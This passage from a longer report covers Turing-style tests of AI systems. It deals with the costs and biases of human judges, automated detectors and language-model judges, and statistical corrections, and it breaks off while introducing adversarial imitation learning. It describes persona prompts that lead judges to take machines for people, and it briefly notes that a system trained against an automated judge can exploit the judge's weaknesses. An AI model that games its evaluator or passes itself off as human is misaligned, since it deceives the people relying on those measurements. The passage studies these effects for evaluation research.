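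Taking a majority vote among judges would make the verdict wrong more often. If each judge had an independent 73% chance of picking the model over a particular person as the human, a majority of three judges would pick it 82% of the time, and a majority of eleven 95% of the time. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because some people are more convincing than others and the chance would vary between real pairs.

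Judges in these studies seem to make the same errors. Students and Prolific participants both picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. Many judges relied on length after it stopped being useful, and participants in the teammates study tended to misread conversational style in the same direction. Recruiting judges from several countries or age groups would help where their expectations differ, but not where they all hold the same mistaken belief.

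Signal detection theory doesn't remove errors caused by misreading a particular sign either. Such a misreading changes which witness seems more human so, unlike a general leaning towards "human" or "machine", it affects d' (the measure of how well judges tell the two apart) and can push it below zero.

Kabbach could reply that the 73% contains no error, because the test measures how well a witness fits the average judge's idea of a normal person. Pooling is appropriate on that definition, but the result then reflects the judges' idea as much as the machine. Kabbach also holds that a machine fails the test if judges regularly prefer it to people.

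### Why scores from different years are not on one scale

Judges' ideas of people and machines also change over time. Hayes and Ford recall that ELIZA struck some people as quite human when it first appeared, because no earlier machine had responded to what someone typed, even in such a simple way. By the time of the Loebner contest, the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA was enough for judges to identify a program as a machine. In the later San Diego experiments, some judges took ELIZA for a person because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot.

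Hayes and Ford expected judges to become better at spotting machines, the way doctors learn to recognise subtle symptoms. The results with GPT-5 suggest this happens unevenly, since frequent chatbot users had adjusted to the newer model and many others had not. But that experiment compared different people at one time. None of these studies showed the same material to judges in different years, so the size of the change is unknown.

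A model and its successor, tested three years apart, might both have a win rate of 60%. If judges have learned the older model's habits by the second test, the successor may have had to be more convincing to get the same score. If they have also come to see careful, well-informed writing as a sign of AI, some human witnesses will have become easier to beat. It is impossible to tell from the two scores alone which change mattered more. Testing people alongside the machine corrects for a general rise in suspicion, but not for a change in how judges interpret particular signs.

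The same problem complicates comparisons over much shorter periods. LLaMa-3.1 had a lower win rate in the fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute ones, which could be due to the extra time, chance, or a change in judges' expectations. The fifteen-minute games took place at least several months later, since they included GPT-5, which came out after Jones and Bergen had published the first results.

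Researchers can check for such changes by retesting an old system alongside the new one, with the same judges, if the old system is still available. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the fifteen-minute experiment, whereas anyone with a copy of LLaMa-3.1 can keep running it. Even when an old system can be retested, a correction based on its new score may not work for every other system. If judges learn to distrust lowercase slang, the score of a persona that depends on it will fall more than that of one that writes in full sentences.

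## What human judges cost when the test is repeated

Retesting an old system alongside a new one corrects for some changes in judges' expectations, but it doubles the number of games. Developers usually need more than one test, because they change the model, the persona prompt, the reply delay or the setting that controls how varied the replies are, and want to know whether each change makes the system seem more human. They can't rely on verdicts about the previous version, since even a change of prompt can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-4.5. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, call the need for new human judgments at every iteration "extremely costly". The San Diego three-party study makes it possible to estimate that cost.

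### The price of one game

Jones and Bergen paid 158 Prolific participants $13.75 each for about 50 minutes, or $16.50 an hour. That came to about $2,170 for 576 usable games, or $3.77 a game.

Every game needs two people, one to judge and one to be the human witness. Jones and Bergen paid for nearly 14 minutes of people's time per usable game, of which at most ten were conversation. The rest was spent on instructions, waiting for a partner, giving verdicts, a final questionnaire and games that did not count.

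The recruitment company, Prolific, also charges a fee, which its *What is your pricing?* page lists as a third of participants' pay for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies. This raises the cost of a game to $5.03 or $5.39. The same page sets a minimum wage of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. At $12 an hour, the pay for a game would fall to $2.74. The San Diego students played about 445 games for course credit instead of wages, but few developers have access to a psychology department's students.

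Longer conversations cost more. In the fifteen-minute experiment, each person played four games instead of eight and spent an hour in conversation. At $16.50 an hour, paying the 205 participants for their conversation time alone would cost $8.54 for each of the 396 usable games.

### The price of precision

To compare two versions, a developer can test each against people and see whether the win rates differ. The number of games needed depends mostly on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

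games per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true win rates, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² calculated from the unrounded values. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table gives the cost of one comparison at $3.77 a game.

| True win rates | Games per version | Pay for both versions | With university fee | With company fee |
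|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 | $690 | $920 | $980 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $2,900 | $3,900 | $4,100 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | $11,800 | $15,700 | $16,800 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | $73,900 | $98,600 | $105,600 |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples its cost. Developers often improve a system through many small changes, but confirming a two-point change costs far more than most teams would pay. A 2026 call for proposals at the University of Amsterdam offers psychologists about €1,000 of Prolific participants' time per project, with the platform fee already covered. That is less than half of what the judges would be paid in a comparison that can detect ten points.

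Testing one version against the 50% mark costs less than comparing two versions, because the mark is fixed and only one win rate has to be estimated. Detecting a true rate of 55% takes about 780 games, a quarter of the 3,120 needed to find out whether a change improved the system by five points. An equivalence test to show that a finished system is within five points of 50% takes about 860 games and would cost $3,240 in pay.

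### Twenty versions

Over a series of versions, the total is:

total cost = batches of games × games per batch × cost per game × (1 + fee)

If the developer tests each of twenty versions once and compares the result with the stored one for the previous version, it needs twenty batches of games. Detecting five-point differences would take about 31,200 games and $117,800 in pay. Detecting ten-point differences would take 7,700 games and $29,000.

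Stored results become less trustworthy as judges' expectations change. A developer who retests the old version each time needs two batches for each of the nineteen comparisons, 38 in all. Judges' pay then rises to $223,900 for five-point differences and $55,200 for ten-point ones.

With nineteen comparisons, there would also be about a 62% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level even if none of the changes made any difference. Keeping that overall risk near 5% requires a stricter threshold, which nearly doubles the number of games. Many developers would accept occasional false positives, but they should then expect some apparent improvements to disappear on retesting.

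Searching for a good prompt can be just as expensive. Jones and Bergen's preliminary round had five prompts and seven models, which gives 35 possible combinations. Testing each combination with 385 games would have cost about $50,800, many times what they paid the Prolific participants in the main experiment. Researchers therefore tend to choose prompts using small samples, in which the best prompt may have scored highest partly by luck.

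### Waiting, paperwork and lost games

Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* advertises more than 200,000 active participants and responses that can start within hours. This vendor's claim fits a questionnaire, which a person can fill in alone at any time, better than a three-party game, which can't begin until two people are online together. Jones and Bergen used a virtual lobby to match players. Even if each comparison took only a day, nineteen would take almost four working weeks. During that time, the developers would either wait or keep changing a system whose last version they had not yet tested.

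University researchers also need approval from an ethics board, as the three-party study received at UC San Diego. Approval normally covers a procedure, so researchers may not need to reapply to test a new model, but they may need to if they change who takes part or what participants are told about the machine. Paying participants can require separate paperwork. James Madison University's guidance on paying Prolific participants mentions a funding request stating the expected number of participants and total cost, a letter of justification and departmental approval. These steps add little to the cost of one large study, but they discourage researchers from running a small test every week.

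Some games always go unused. 158 people playing eight rounds each, two to a game, would fill 632 games, 56 more than Jones and Bergen could use. The $2,170 also leaves out any payments to people they excluded altogether. The loss can be much larger without a steady supply of partners, as in their 2023 public test, where they discarded nearly a third of the games. Prolific doesn't charge for people who abandon a study or run out of time, which limits the cost of dropouts but not of careless players who finish.

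### Judges who learn or tire

A developer could save on recruitment and training by keeping the same judges for all twenty versions. But judges who have talked to six versions of a nineteen-year-old persona that types in lowercase and uses slang will probably recognise the seventh. The win rate would then fall even if the system had improved. Judges can also tire and stop reading closely, which makes a poor system look better.

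Some evidence suggests that judging changes with experience even within one session. In the three-party study, the number of games a judge had completed was significantly related to accuracy among the Prolific participants but not among the students. If the relationship is real, it did not depend on feedback, because the participants received none. Regular judges who get feedback might learn faster. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether practice with feedback helps people detect AI.

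The safest remedy is to use new judges each time, but that takes many people. At the San Diego rate of 158 people per 576 games, the 38 batches for five-point differences would need about 16,300 participants. Prolific had about 102,000 active participants in the United States in 2026, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), so one developer who wanted American judges would use about a sixth of them. A compromise is to let people return after a long gap and to mix returning and new judges in every batch, so that any difference between the two groups can be seen.

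### Experts

Some systems need judges with specialist knowledge. A simulated patient, for example, may fool an ordinary volunteer but not a doctor. Prolific's *Domain Experts* suggests starting rates for verified specialists of $30 an hour for language specialists, $50 for programmers and scientists, and $100 for healthcare professionals. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI output, advertised average pay of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

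If the judge is a programmer earning $50 an hour and the human witness is an ordinary participant earning $16.50, the pay for a game with the San Diego timings roughly doubles to $7.60. With a doctor earning $100 an hour as the judge, it rises to $13.30. The comparison that cost $2,900 with ordinary judges would then cost about $5,900 with programmers and $10,300 with doctors, and more if the human witness also had to be a doctor.

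These estimates assume that an expert can reach a verdict in a few minutes, but some behaviour takes much longer to examine. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts checked whether three AI programming systems had met the requirements of 55 tasks. They spent about 58 hours on their individual judgments and another 28.5 hours discussing their disagreements to reach a consensus. At $50 an hour, that is about $4,300 in total for a single run of each system. Before the discussion, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. These experts were grading the work, but a judge deciding whether a person or a program had written a whole software project would have to do much the same reading.

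### Paid participants who use AI

A participant who secretly uses a chatbot does more harm in a Turing-style test than in most research. If a judge pastes the conversation into a chatbot and copies its answer, the chatbot is doing the judging, and if a human witness does the same, the judge is comparing two machines.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants to their records on the site. They found that ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

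Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks. They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and their survey included questions that required written answers, which make pasting more likely. Sehgal and colleagues observed actual use across many kinds of task, so their figure is the better guide to Prolific as a whole. It could still be too low, because they saw only ChatGPT use and most of their participants also used other AI services, or too high, because everyone they observed used ChatGPT at least weekly.

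The effect on a win rate is easy to estimate if one assumes that a witness using AI seems exactly as human as the machine under test. Judges then have to guess in those games, so:

observed win rate = (1 − a) × true win rate + a × 50%

where a is the share of human witnesses using AI. For a machine with a true win rate of 40%, AI use by 1% of witnesses gives an observed rate of 40.1%, and 8% gives 40.8%. Both errors are small beside the uncertainty from a few hundred games. At 84%, the observed rate would be 48.4%, and a machine that judges could detect fairly well would look almost indistinguishable from people. The choice of recruitment site therefore matters more than any statistical refinement. Yet in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 47% of those with experience of crowdsourcing had used Mechanical Turk, against 53% for Prolific. Their most common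 purpose, at 58%, was to evaluate the output of AI models.

Refusing to pay for AI-assisted work has so far been a weak deterrent. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, researchers approved 99.6%, including all 60 that had a payment decision and whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only written answers, but half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Verdicts in Turing-style tests also take a fixed format.

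Asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 Prolific participants who were asked. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but made the data worse in other ways. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking the quality of each participant's work across studies, since a few people cause most of the problem. That favours a panel of known, reliable judges, which is hard to combine with the need for judges who have not yet learned how a system tends to respond.

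### Spending less while keeping human judges

The largest saving comes from pairing two versions directly and asking judges which seems more human. If the old version has a win rate of 50% against people and the new one 55%, then under the Bradley-Terry model, judges should prefer the new one 55% of the time. Detecting that preference takes about 780 verdicts in total. Each game needs only one person, so judges' pay is about $1,500, an eighth of the $11,800 for testing both versions against people. All nineteen comparisons in a series of twenty versions would cost about $28,100.

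A developer can save more by ending games between two versions once one has clearly beaten the other, since further games would add little information, and using the remaining games on close rivals. However, direct pairing doesn't compare the versions with people. Each version might beat the one before it because it is a little more like the judges' idea of a person, while moving further from actual people. The prediction of 55% also assumes that all the versions fit on one scale. Adding 860 games against people at the end would cost another $3,240 and show whether the final version is close to the 50% mark.

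Stopping early saves money when the answer is clear. The developer might plan to check the results five times and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Using the ordinary 5% threshold at every check would raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall risk at 5%, but the maximum number of games must grow by 23% to preserve the 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

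With that plan, the first look at the results comes after 384 games per version, or $2,900 in pay. A 20-point difference would almost always end the test there, and a ten-point difference would do so about two times in three. If there is no difference, the test will usually run to the end and cost $14,500 instead of $11,800. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the difference, because a test is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look larger than it is. It is therefore better for deciding which version to keep than for estimating how human either version seems.

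With transcripts, researchers need fewer human witnesses, and they can reduce the number further by taking the human side from existing conversations. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 360 Prolific participants compare real people's stored messages with generated ones. The study collected 3,600 usable verdicts, or ten per person, compared with fewer than four per person in the San Diego study.

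Because six people judged each item, the extra verdicts add less information than their number suggests. Each model received 600 verdicts for each type of conversation, with margins of error from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, whereas 600 independent verdicts would have given a margin of about four. In the least precise case, the 600 verdicts carried about as much information as 260 independent ones.

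Judges can't question the people who wrote stored human messages. The messages also become dated, so a judge may identify the person by a reference to last year's news, and a model may have seen the messages in training. If the sample happens to contain unusually stiff or careless writers, every version will look more human than it should. That error partly cancels when two versions are tested against the same sample, so reused messages are better for ranking versions than for deciding whether any of them passes.

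Another approach is to shorten the time each judge spends looking. In HYPE, a method that Sharon Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2019 for generated images, judges see a picture for a fraction of a second and say whether it is real or fake. Exposures get shorter after correct answers and longer after mistakes, until the procedure settles on the time a judge needs to tell the two apart reliably. Judges need more time when the image generator is more convincing. A second version of HYPE has no time limit and just counts mistakes, which makes it easier to run.

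Showing judges each sample for a short, fixed time produces many verdicts per paid minute, and the scores can still distinguish two generators that judges would easily detect given more time. The method works for pictures because judges can spot a misplaced ear on a face at a glance. It might also work for clips of a voice or of a character running through a game. It works badly for conversation, because a judge who reads one line can notice a stiff phrase but cannot tell that a witness forgets earlier answers, agrees with everything or never loses patience. A developer who relied on this method would improve the system's first impression and leave those faults in place.

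## Replacing human judges with automated ones

An automated judge is a classifier or language model that gives the verdict in place of a person. It could read the transcripts from all twenty versions of a system in an afternoon, for a small fraction of what human verdicts cost. A developer might use it either to work out whether a machine produced a piece of behaviour or to predict whether people would think one did.

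An automated judge can be excellent at detecting machines and useless for predicting which player people will pick as the human. In the San Diego study, people picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human in 73% of games. An automated judge that always identified the machine would disagree with them in 73% of those games and give the model a win rate of zero. That would suit a website that wants to keep bots out but badly mislead a developer who wants to know how human the model seems.

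Researchers mostly train automated judges to tell machines from humans, because whoever runs the experiment already knows which witnesses were machines. Training a judge to predict human verdicts requires collecting those verdicts from people.

The idea of a machine as judge is older than language models. In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which the machine has to tell people from machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Watt would pass a machine that did as well as human judges, because this would suggest that it recognises minds as people do. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of that, because two judges who are each right 55% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, give the same verdict on only about half of the pairs they see.

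### The Navigation Turing Test

Early automated judges of game characters used hand-written rules that marked a character down for getting stuck, bumping into things or falling off the map. For the Navigation Turing Test, Devlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the game studio Ninja Theory instead trained classifiers to recognise human movement.

In the game, a character starts on an island, jumps across to a map about 500 metres long and runs to one of 16 possible targets. Seven people recorded 140 runs in total. The researchers cut the last seconds of these videos because the players had stood still while stopping the recording. They also trained two agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for doing well at a task. The symbolic agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing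 how far away its surroundings were. Both learned to reach the target reliably, so success alone would not distinguish them from people.

Sixty Microsoft employees, in two groups of 30, watched pairs of videos side by side and said which was more likely to show a human player. Each participant judged ten pairs, six showing a human player and an agent and four showing the two agents. The first group picked the human over the hybrid agent 84% of the time, and the second group picked the human over the symbolic agent 77% of the time.

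On those figures, the symbolic agent seems more human than the hybrid. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the hybrid only 39% of the time. But when judges compared the two directly, they favoured the hybrid in 78% of verdicts in the first group and 62% in the second. Everyone in a group saw the same ten pairs, so a few unusual videos could explain the contradiction. Devlin and colleagues also suspect that verdicts depended on what else the judges had just watched, since the two groups differed even about the same two agents.

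The researchers then trained six classifiers. Two received the character's position at each moment, and two received the video frames. The fifth received a drawing of the route from above, and the sixth a "bar code" that squeezed every frame into a single line. All six learned by reducing the same loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is:

L = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if a person made the recording and 0 if an agent did, and p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a person made it. For a human recording, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The formula does not include human verdicts. Devlin and colleagues assumed that verdicts would be too expensive to collect for training, so they used them only to test the finished classifiers.

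On recordings by new players, the two classifiers that received positions were the most accurate, at 85.0%, and the one that saw the route from above was the least accurate, at 58.3%. This was unexpected because the human judges had watched videos without seeing any coordinates. The video classifiers had probably learned peculiarities of the few recordings they trained on.

The classifiers agreed with people's verdicts just as often as with the truth because, in every pair with a person and an agent, most human judges had picked the person. These pairs therefore could not show whether a classifier had learned to identify the human or to predict which one people would think was human.

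All six classifiers did poorly on the pairs with two agents. Their rankings of the videos correlated only weakly with people's, and sometimes negatively. The loss formula helps to explain why, since both agents have a y of 0. Training therefore pushes p towards zero for each of them and gives the classifier no information about which looks more human. This is a problem for developers, who are always comparing two agents when they check whether the latest version improves on the previous one. The evidence for this failure is thin, since the two groups saw at most eight such pairs, but Devlin and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved and advise against using such a classifier directly as a training reward.

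### Detectors and language models as judges

A language model can act as a judge without special training. Hager and colleagues tested this on 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego three-party study. Each pair contains one judge's conversations with a person and with a machine, and the automated judge has to identify which witness was human.

GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89.4% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 77.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9%. The people who had held the conversations were right only 54.6% of the time, even though they had chosen the questions.

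The results for the language models and for people depended heavily on whether the machine had a persona prompt. The table gives the machines' win rates.

| Judge | Machines without persona prompt, including ELIZA | Machines with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% |

GPTZero was right about 93% of the time across the modern models, and it did about as well with the persona prompt as without it. It identified ELIZA as the machine only 59% of the time, while both language models did so every time.

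GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in text, such as how easily a language model could have predicted each word. Telling a model to use slang and short replies apparently leaves enough of these patterns for GPTZero to detect. ELIZA's rule-based replies don't have the same patterns, so GPTZero often missed a program that an attentive reader would suspect. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more a detector of language models than of AI in general. Claude and GPT-5.5 could recognise that ELIZA's answers made little sense, but a believable character misled them, as it did people.

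GPTZero is clearly the best of these judges at detecting bots, but the worst for a developer who wants to know whether adding a persona prompt helped. People's verdicts show a large improvement, and so do those of both language models, although the language models' win rates are too low. GPTZero would show little change. It would also rank ELIZA, with a win rate of 41%, well above GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, whereas people ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

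Even the language models may be poor at predicting individual human verdicts. If Claude's mistakes were unrelated to people's, the two would agree on about 48% of the pairs with a persona prompt. On the same assumption, GPTZero would agree with people on about 41%, because it is right more often than Claude and people were usually wrong. Actual agreement could be higher, since some conversations probably mislead both people and automated judges.

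The high scores may also be hard to repeat with newer witnesses, because the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have seen text by those models in training. Older or smaller judges did much worse. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%, which is significantly worse than guessing. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 barely improved, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58%.

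### Voices, captions and eye movements

In the speech test, Li and colleagues gave nine off-the-shelf AI models the same recordings that people had judged. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The table compares people with three of those models and a judge that Li and colleagues trained for this task.

| Judge | People judged human | Live systems judged human | Scripted voices judged human | All verdicts correct |
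|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 16% | 36% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 27% | 42% | 63% |
| GPT-4o (audio version) | 96% | 73% | 99% | 41% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 11% | 15% | 27% | 57% |
| Specially trained judge | 95% | 3% | 7% | 96% |

The last column is a poor guide to how well the models could tell human speakers from machines. Always answering "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, more often than any of the nine models. SeaLLMs-Audio came second of the nine mainly because it called most speakers machines, including most of the human ones.

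GPT-4o had the opposite bias and called nearly every voice human, but it still distinguished people from the live systems. Its sensitivity (d') between them was about 1.2, compared with 1.5 for human listeners and 0.8 for Gemini, the most accurate of the nine. A stricter threshold for calling a voice human would have made GPT-4o much more accurate on those recordings, but it would not have helped with the scripted voices, which the model rated as more human than people.

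Li and colleagues built their own judge by training an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate each recording on the 18 features they had used to diagnose the systems. A simple formula combines the ratings into a verdict. This judge caught 93% of the scripted voices, although its training had included none. The same model, fine-tuned in a more ordinary way, caught only 10% of them and was right 57% of the time.

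This judge also correctly classified 97% of 192 recordings from three other collections, one with background noise. But those recordings contained only people or synthetic dialogues, and the live systems in the main test were the same nine the judge had trained on. It is unknown how well the judge would detect a tenth system or a new version of one of the nine.

The automated judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* had similar advantages. Most were support vector machines, simple classifiers that learn a boundary between two groups of examples. The table gives their results on four of the six tasks. The results for the last two are as Antipov reports them, and d' is calculated from the rates.

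| Task | People's answers identified | Machines' answers identified | d', automated judge | d', human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captioning | 72% | 83% | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| Conversation | 65% | 67% | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Object detection | 90% | 72% | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| Attention prediction | 79% | 80% | 1.65 | 0.33 |

The caption classifier did this without any information about the photographs, and the conversation classifier saw one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange. But the classifiers, unlike the people, had trained on many labelled answers from the same machines. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people received in a short practice session, people did better on captions, the classifier did better on word association, and they did about equally well on conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate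 a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that people also overtook the classifiers on colours, but the classifiers still did better on objects and gaze.

The classifiers also did worse on machines they had not been trained on. They still beat human judges on captions and word association, but did slightly worse than them on conversation. A developer's next version would also be new to the classifiers, although it will usually resemble the previous version more than two unrelated chatbots resemble each other.

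Blenderbot shows most clearly that detecting machines and predicting people's verdicts are different tasks. It was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect and the hardest for people. Ranking the chatbots by how often they went undetected by the classifier would therefore have put the one that people found most human last.

### Why the results conflict

In October 2026, news reports described a study in which AI models failed almost completely as judges. According to *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) likewise reports that current models fail to tell people from AI. This result seems impossible to reconcile with Claude's 78% in the San Diego conversations.

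Three correct identifications of an AI mean little without the number of AI participants and the number of people mislabelled as AI. Suppose half of the 98 tests involved an AI. If the chatbots also mislabelled three people, they could not tell the two groups apart at all. If they mislabelled no people, d' would be about 0.85, better than people managed against GPT-4 in the 2024 two-party test. A chatbot that almost always answers "human" will identify very few machines, whether or not it can tell the groups apart.

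*Represented but misread* (November 2026) shows how strong this leaning can be. Four commercial models judged short German chat messages one at a time. Each called at most 16% of the AI-written messages AI, and the two models that had written them were no better at recognising their own. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings did help to distinguish the two kinds of message. Using them to pick out the AI message from a random pair of one human and one AI message would give the right answer between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. That range includes the 78% that the same model achieved in the San Diego pairs.

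Much of the conflict therefore comes from how researchers ask the question. A judge strongly biased towards answering "human" fails when it assesses one witness at a time, but the bias cancels out when it has to choose between two. GPTZero was right about 77% of single conversations and 89% of pairs. Signal detection theory predicts that the change of format alone would raise accuracy to about 86%.

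Some failures have causes other than a leaning. GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model in the German study, gave confidence ratings that put the messages in the wrong order, and a choice based on them would have been right only 20% to 34% of the time. In open models, the researcher could also examine the internal states that lead to an answer. A simple classifier applied to those states separated human from AI texts well, even when the model's answers did not. The states contained information about the relevant differences, but the model either did not use it in its answers or treated the differences as signs of the wrong source.

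Training with correct labels can fix such answers, but only for material similar to the training examples. Adding 2,000 labelled news texts to one model's training improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its answers about chat messages. The near-perfect judge of speech and the classifiers in the vision tasks had an advantage because they were trained on the kind of material they later judged. The seven chatbots and the nine models in the speech test were general-purpose systems.

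An automated judge's lead over people also depends on how accurate the people were in that study. Human listeners were right about voices 73% of the time, so an automated judge with Claude's 78% accuracy would have beaten them by only 5 points. In the San Diego conversations, Claude's 78% was 23 points ahead of people because the persona prompts had misled them so often.

### Checking a judge against human verdicts

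None of these accuracy figures shows whether an automated judge can replace people in measuring perceived humanness. To find out, a developer has to compare the automated judge's verdicts with human ones on recent conversations that were not used to train or choose it.

An automated judge should not be expected to agree perfectly with human judges, because people disagree with each other. If 70% of people would pick the machine in a given pair, two people chosen at random agree about that pair only 58% of the time. An automated judge that predicts the majority verdict would agree with a random person 70% of the time and could not do better. A judge is more useful if it gives a probability. Across the pairs where it predicts that 60% of people will pick the machine, about 60% of human verdicts should be for the machine.

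A developer with enough stored human verdicts can also train the judge on them. The loss formula from the Navigation Turing Test still works if y stands for what people decided instead of who made the recording. Two agents then no longer have the same label, so training can teach the classifier which of them looks more human.

The judge also needs to be tested on pairs of machines that people have already ranked. A judge that guessed at random would get at least seven of eight pairs right 3.5% of the time, so six out of eight would not be convincing. The pairs should include small differences as well as large ones. Claude and GPT-5.5 both detected the effect of the persona prompt, but that prompt changed the win rate with human judges by 29 points, so the result does not show that they could detect the five-point improvements developers more often make. Ranking such close pairs takes many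 human verdicts, so a developer will probably have only a few to test with.

### Correcting the average with a small human sample

A judge that is often wrong can still help to estimate a win rate if people check a random sample of its verdicts. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. One way to write it is:

corrected win rate = h + λ × (A − a)

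Here h is the win rate according to human judges in the sample of transcripts, a is the win rate according to the automated judge in the same sample, and A is the win rate according to the automated judge in all the remaining transcripts. The weight λ determines how much the automated judge's results can change the estimate. It is 1 in the original method, and a later version uses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error.

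Suppose a developer has 5,400 pairs of transcripts, and people judge 400 chosen at random. They pick the machine in 50% of those pairs. The automated judge picks the machine in 32% of the same 400 pairs and agrees with people on 73% of them. In the remaining 5,000 pairs, it picks the machine 30% of the time.

| Estimate | Win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Automated judge alone | 30% | ±1.3 points |
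| People alone | 50% | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected, with λ at 1 | 48% | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected, with the best λ (0.49) | 49% | ±4.3 points |

The automated judge alone gives the most precise estimate, but it is wrong by nearly 20 points. Its small margin of error accounts only for chance in which transcripts it read, not for its own bias. The correction removes that bias. With the best λ, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 515 human verdicts, so the 5,000 automated verdicts replace about 115 human ones.

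The stronger the correlation between automated and human verdicts, the fewer human verdicts are needed. When transcripts without human verdicts are plentiful, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about four-fifths.

Such a high correlation becomes impossible as a system approaches the 50% mark. If the share of people who would pick the machine is spread evenly between 30% and 70% across transcripts, even an automated judge that predicted each share exactly would have a correlation of only 0.23 with individual human verdicts, and would save about 5% of those verdicts. The method saves the most verdicts early in development, when some conversations clearly give the machine away and others do not, and the fewest at the end, when the developer wants to know whether the system passes.

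People must judge a random sample of the transcripts the developer wants to score. If they judge only the conversations the automated judge found difficult, the correction will be wrong for the easy ones. The human verdicts must also come from the kind of test the developer cares about. Verdicts from readers can correct an estimate of how a system seems to readers, but not of how it would do under live questioning.

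### Rechecking after a change

A correction that worked for one version may be wrong for the next, as Hager and colleagues' results roughly illustrate. Without the persona prompt, the machines' win rate was 27 points lower with Claude as judge than with people. With persona prompts, their win rate was 41% with Claude as judge. A developer who added the same 27 points would estimate a win rate of 68%, but the rate with human judges was 60%. Changing the prompt caused an error of eight points, which is larger than most of the improvements a developer would be trying to measure.

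Each important change therefore needs a new sample of human verdicts. The sample can be small if the developer only wants to check that the automated judge is not making large errors. A sample of 100 verdicts has a margin of error of about ten points, so it would detect a failure like GPTZero's with ELIZA but not an error of eight points.

The automated judge can change too. On the same 557 pairs, GPT-5.4 was right 68% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, both at their high reasoning setting. If a developer switched from one to the other partway through a series of tests, a system that had not changed would seem less human. Developers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open model, or by recording the exact version of a commercial model and using it for as long as its owner offers it. If they have to switch, the new judge can rescore all the old transcripts, which would be expensive with human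 judges.

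## Training a system to pass

A judge's verdicts can be used to compare finished versions of a system, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that a program learns to pass the test. Training takes many thousands of verdicts, so in practice the judge is automated, and the program can learn to exploit any weakness in it.

### A judge that keeps learning

The method is older than today's chatbots. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, wanted a program to imitate an expert from recordings alone. Copying the expert's action in each situation works badly with few recordings, because a small mistake takes the imitator into situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon instead trained the imitator alongside a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether the expert or the imitator produced a piece of behaviour. Three steps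 repeat:

1. The imitator acts, and the software records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on these recordings and the expert's, with correct labels.
3. The imitator trains to earn a higher reward from the updated discriminator.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives a typical reward:

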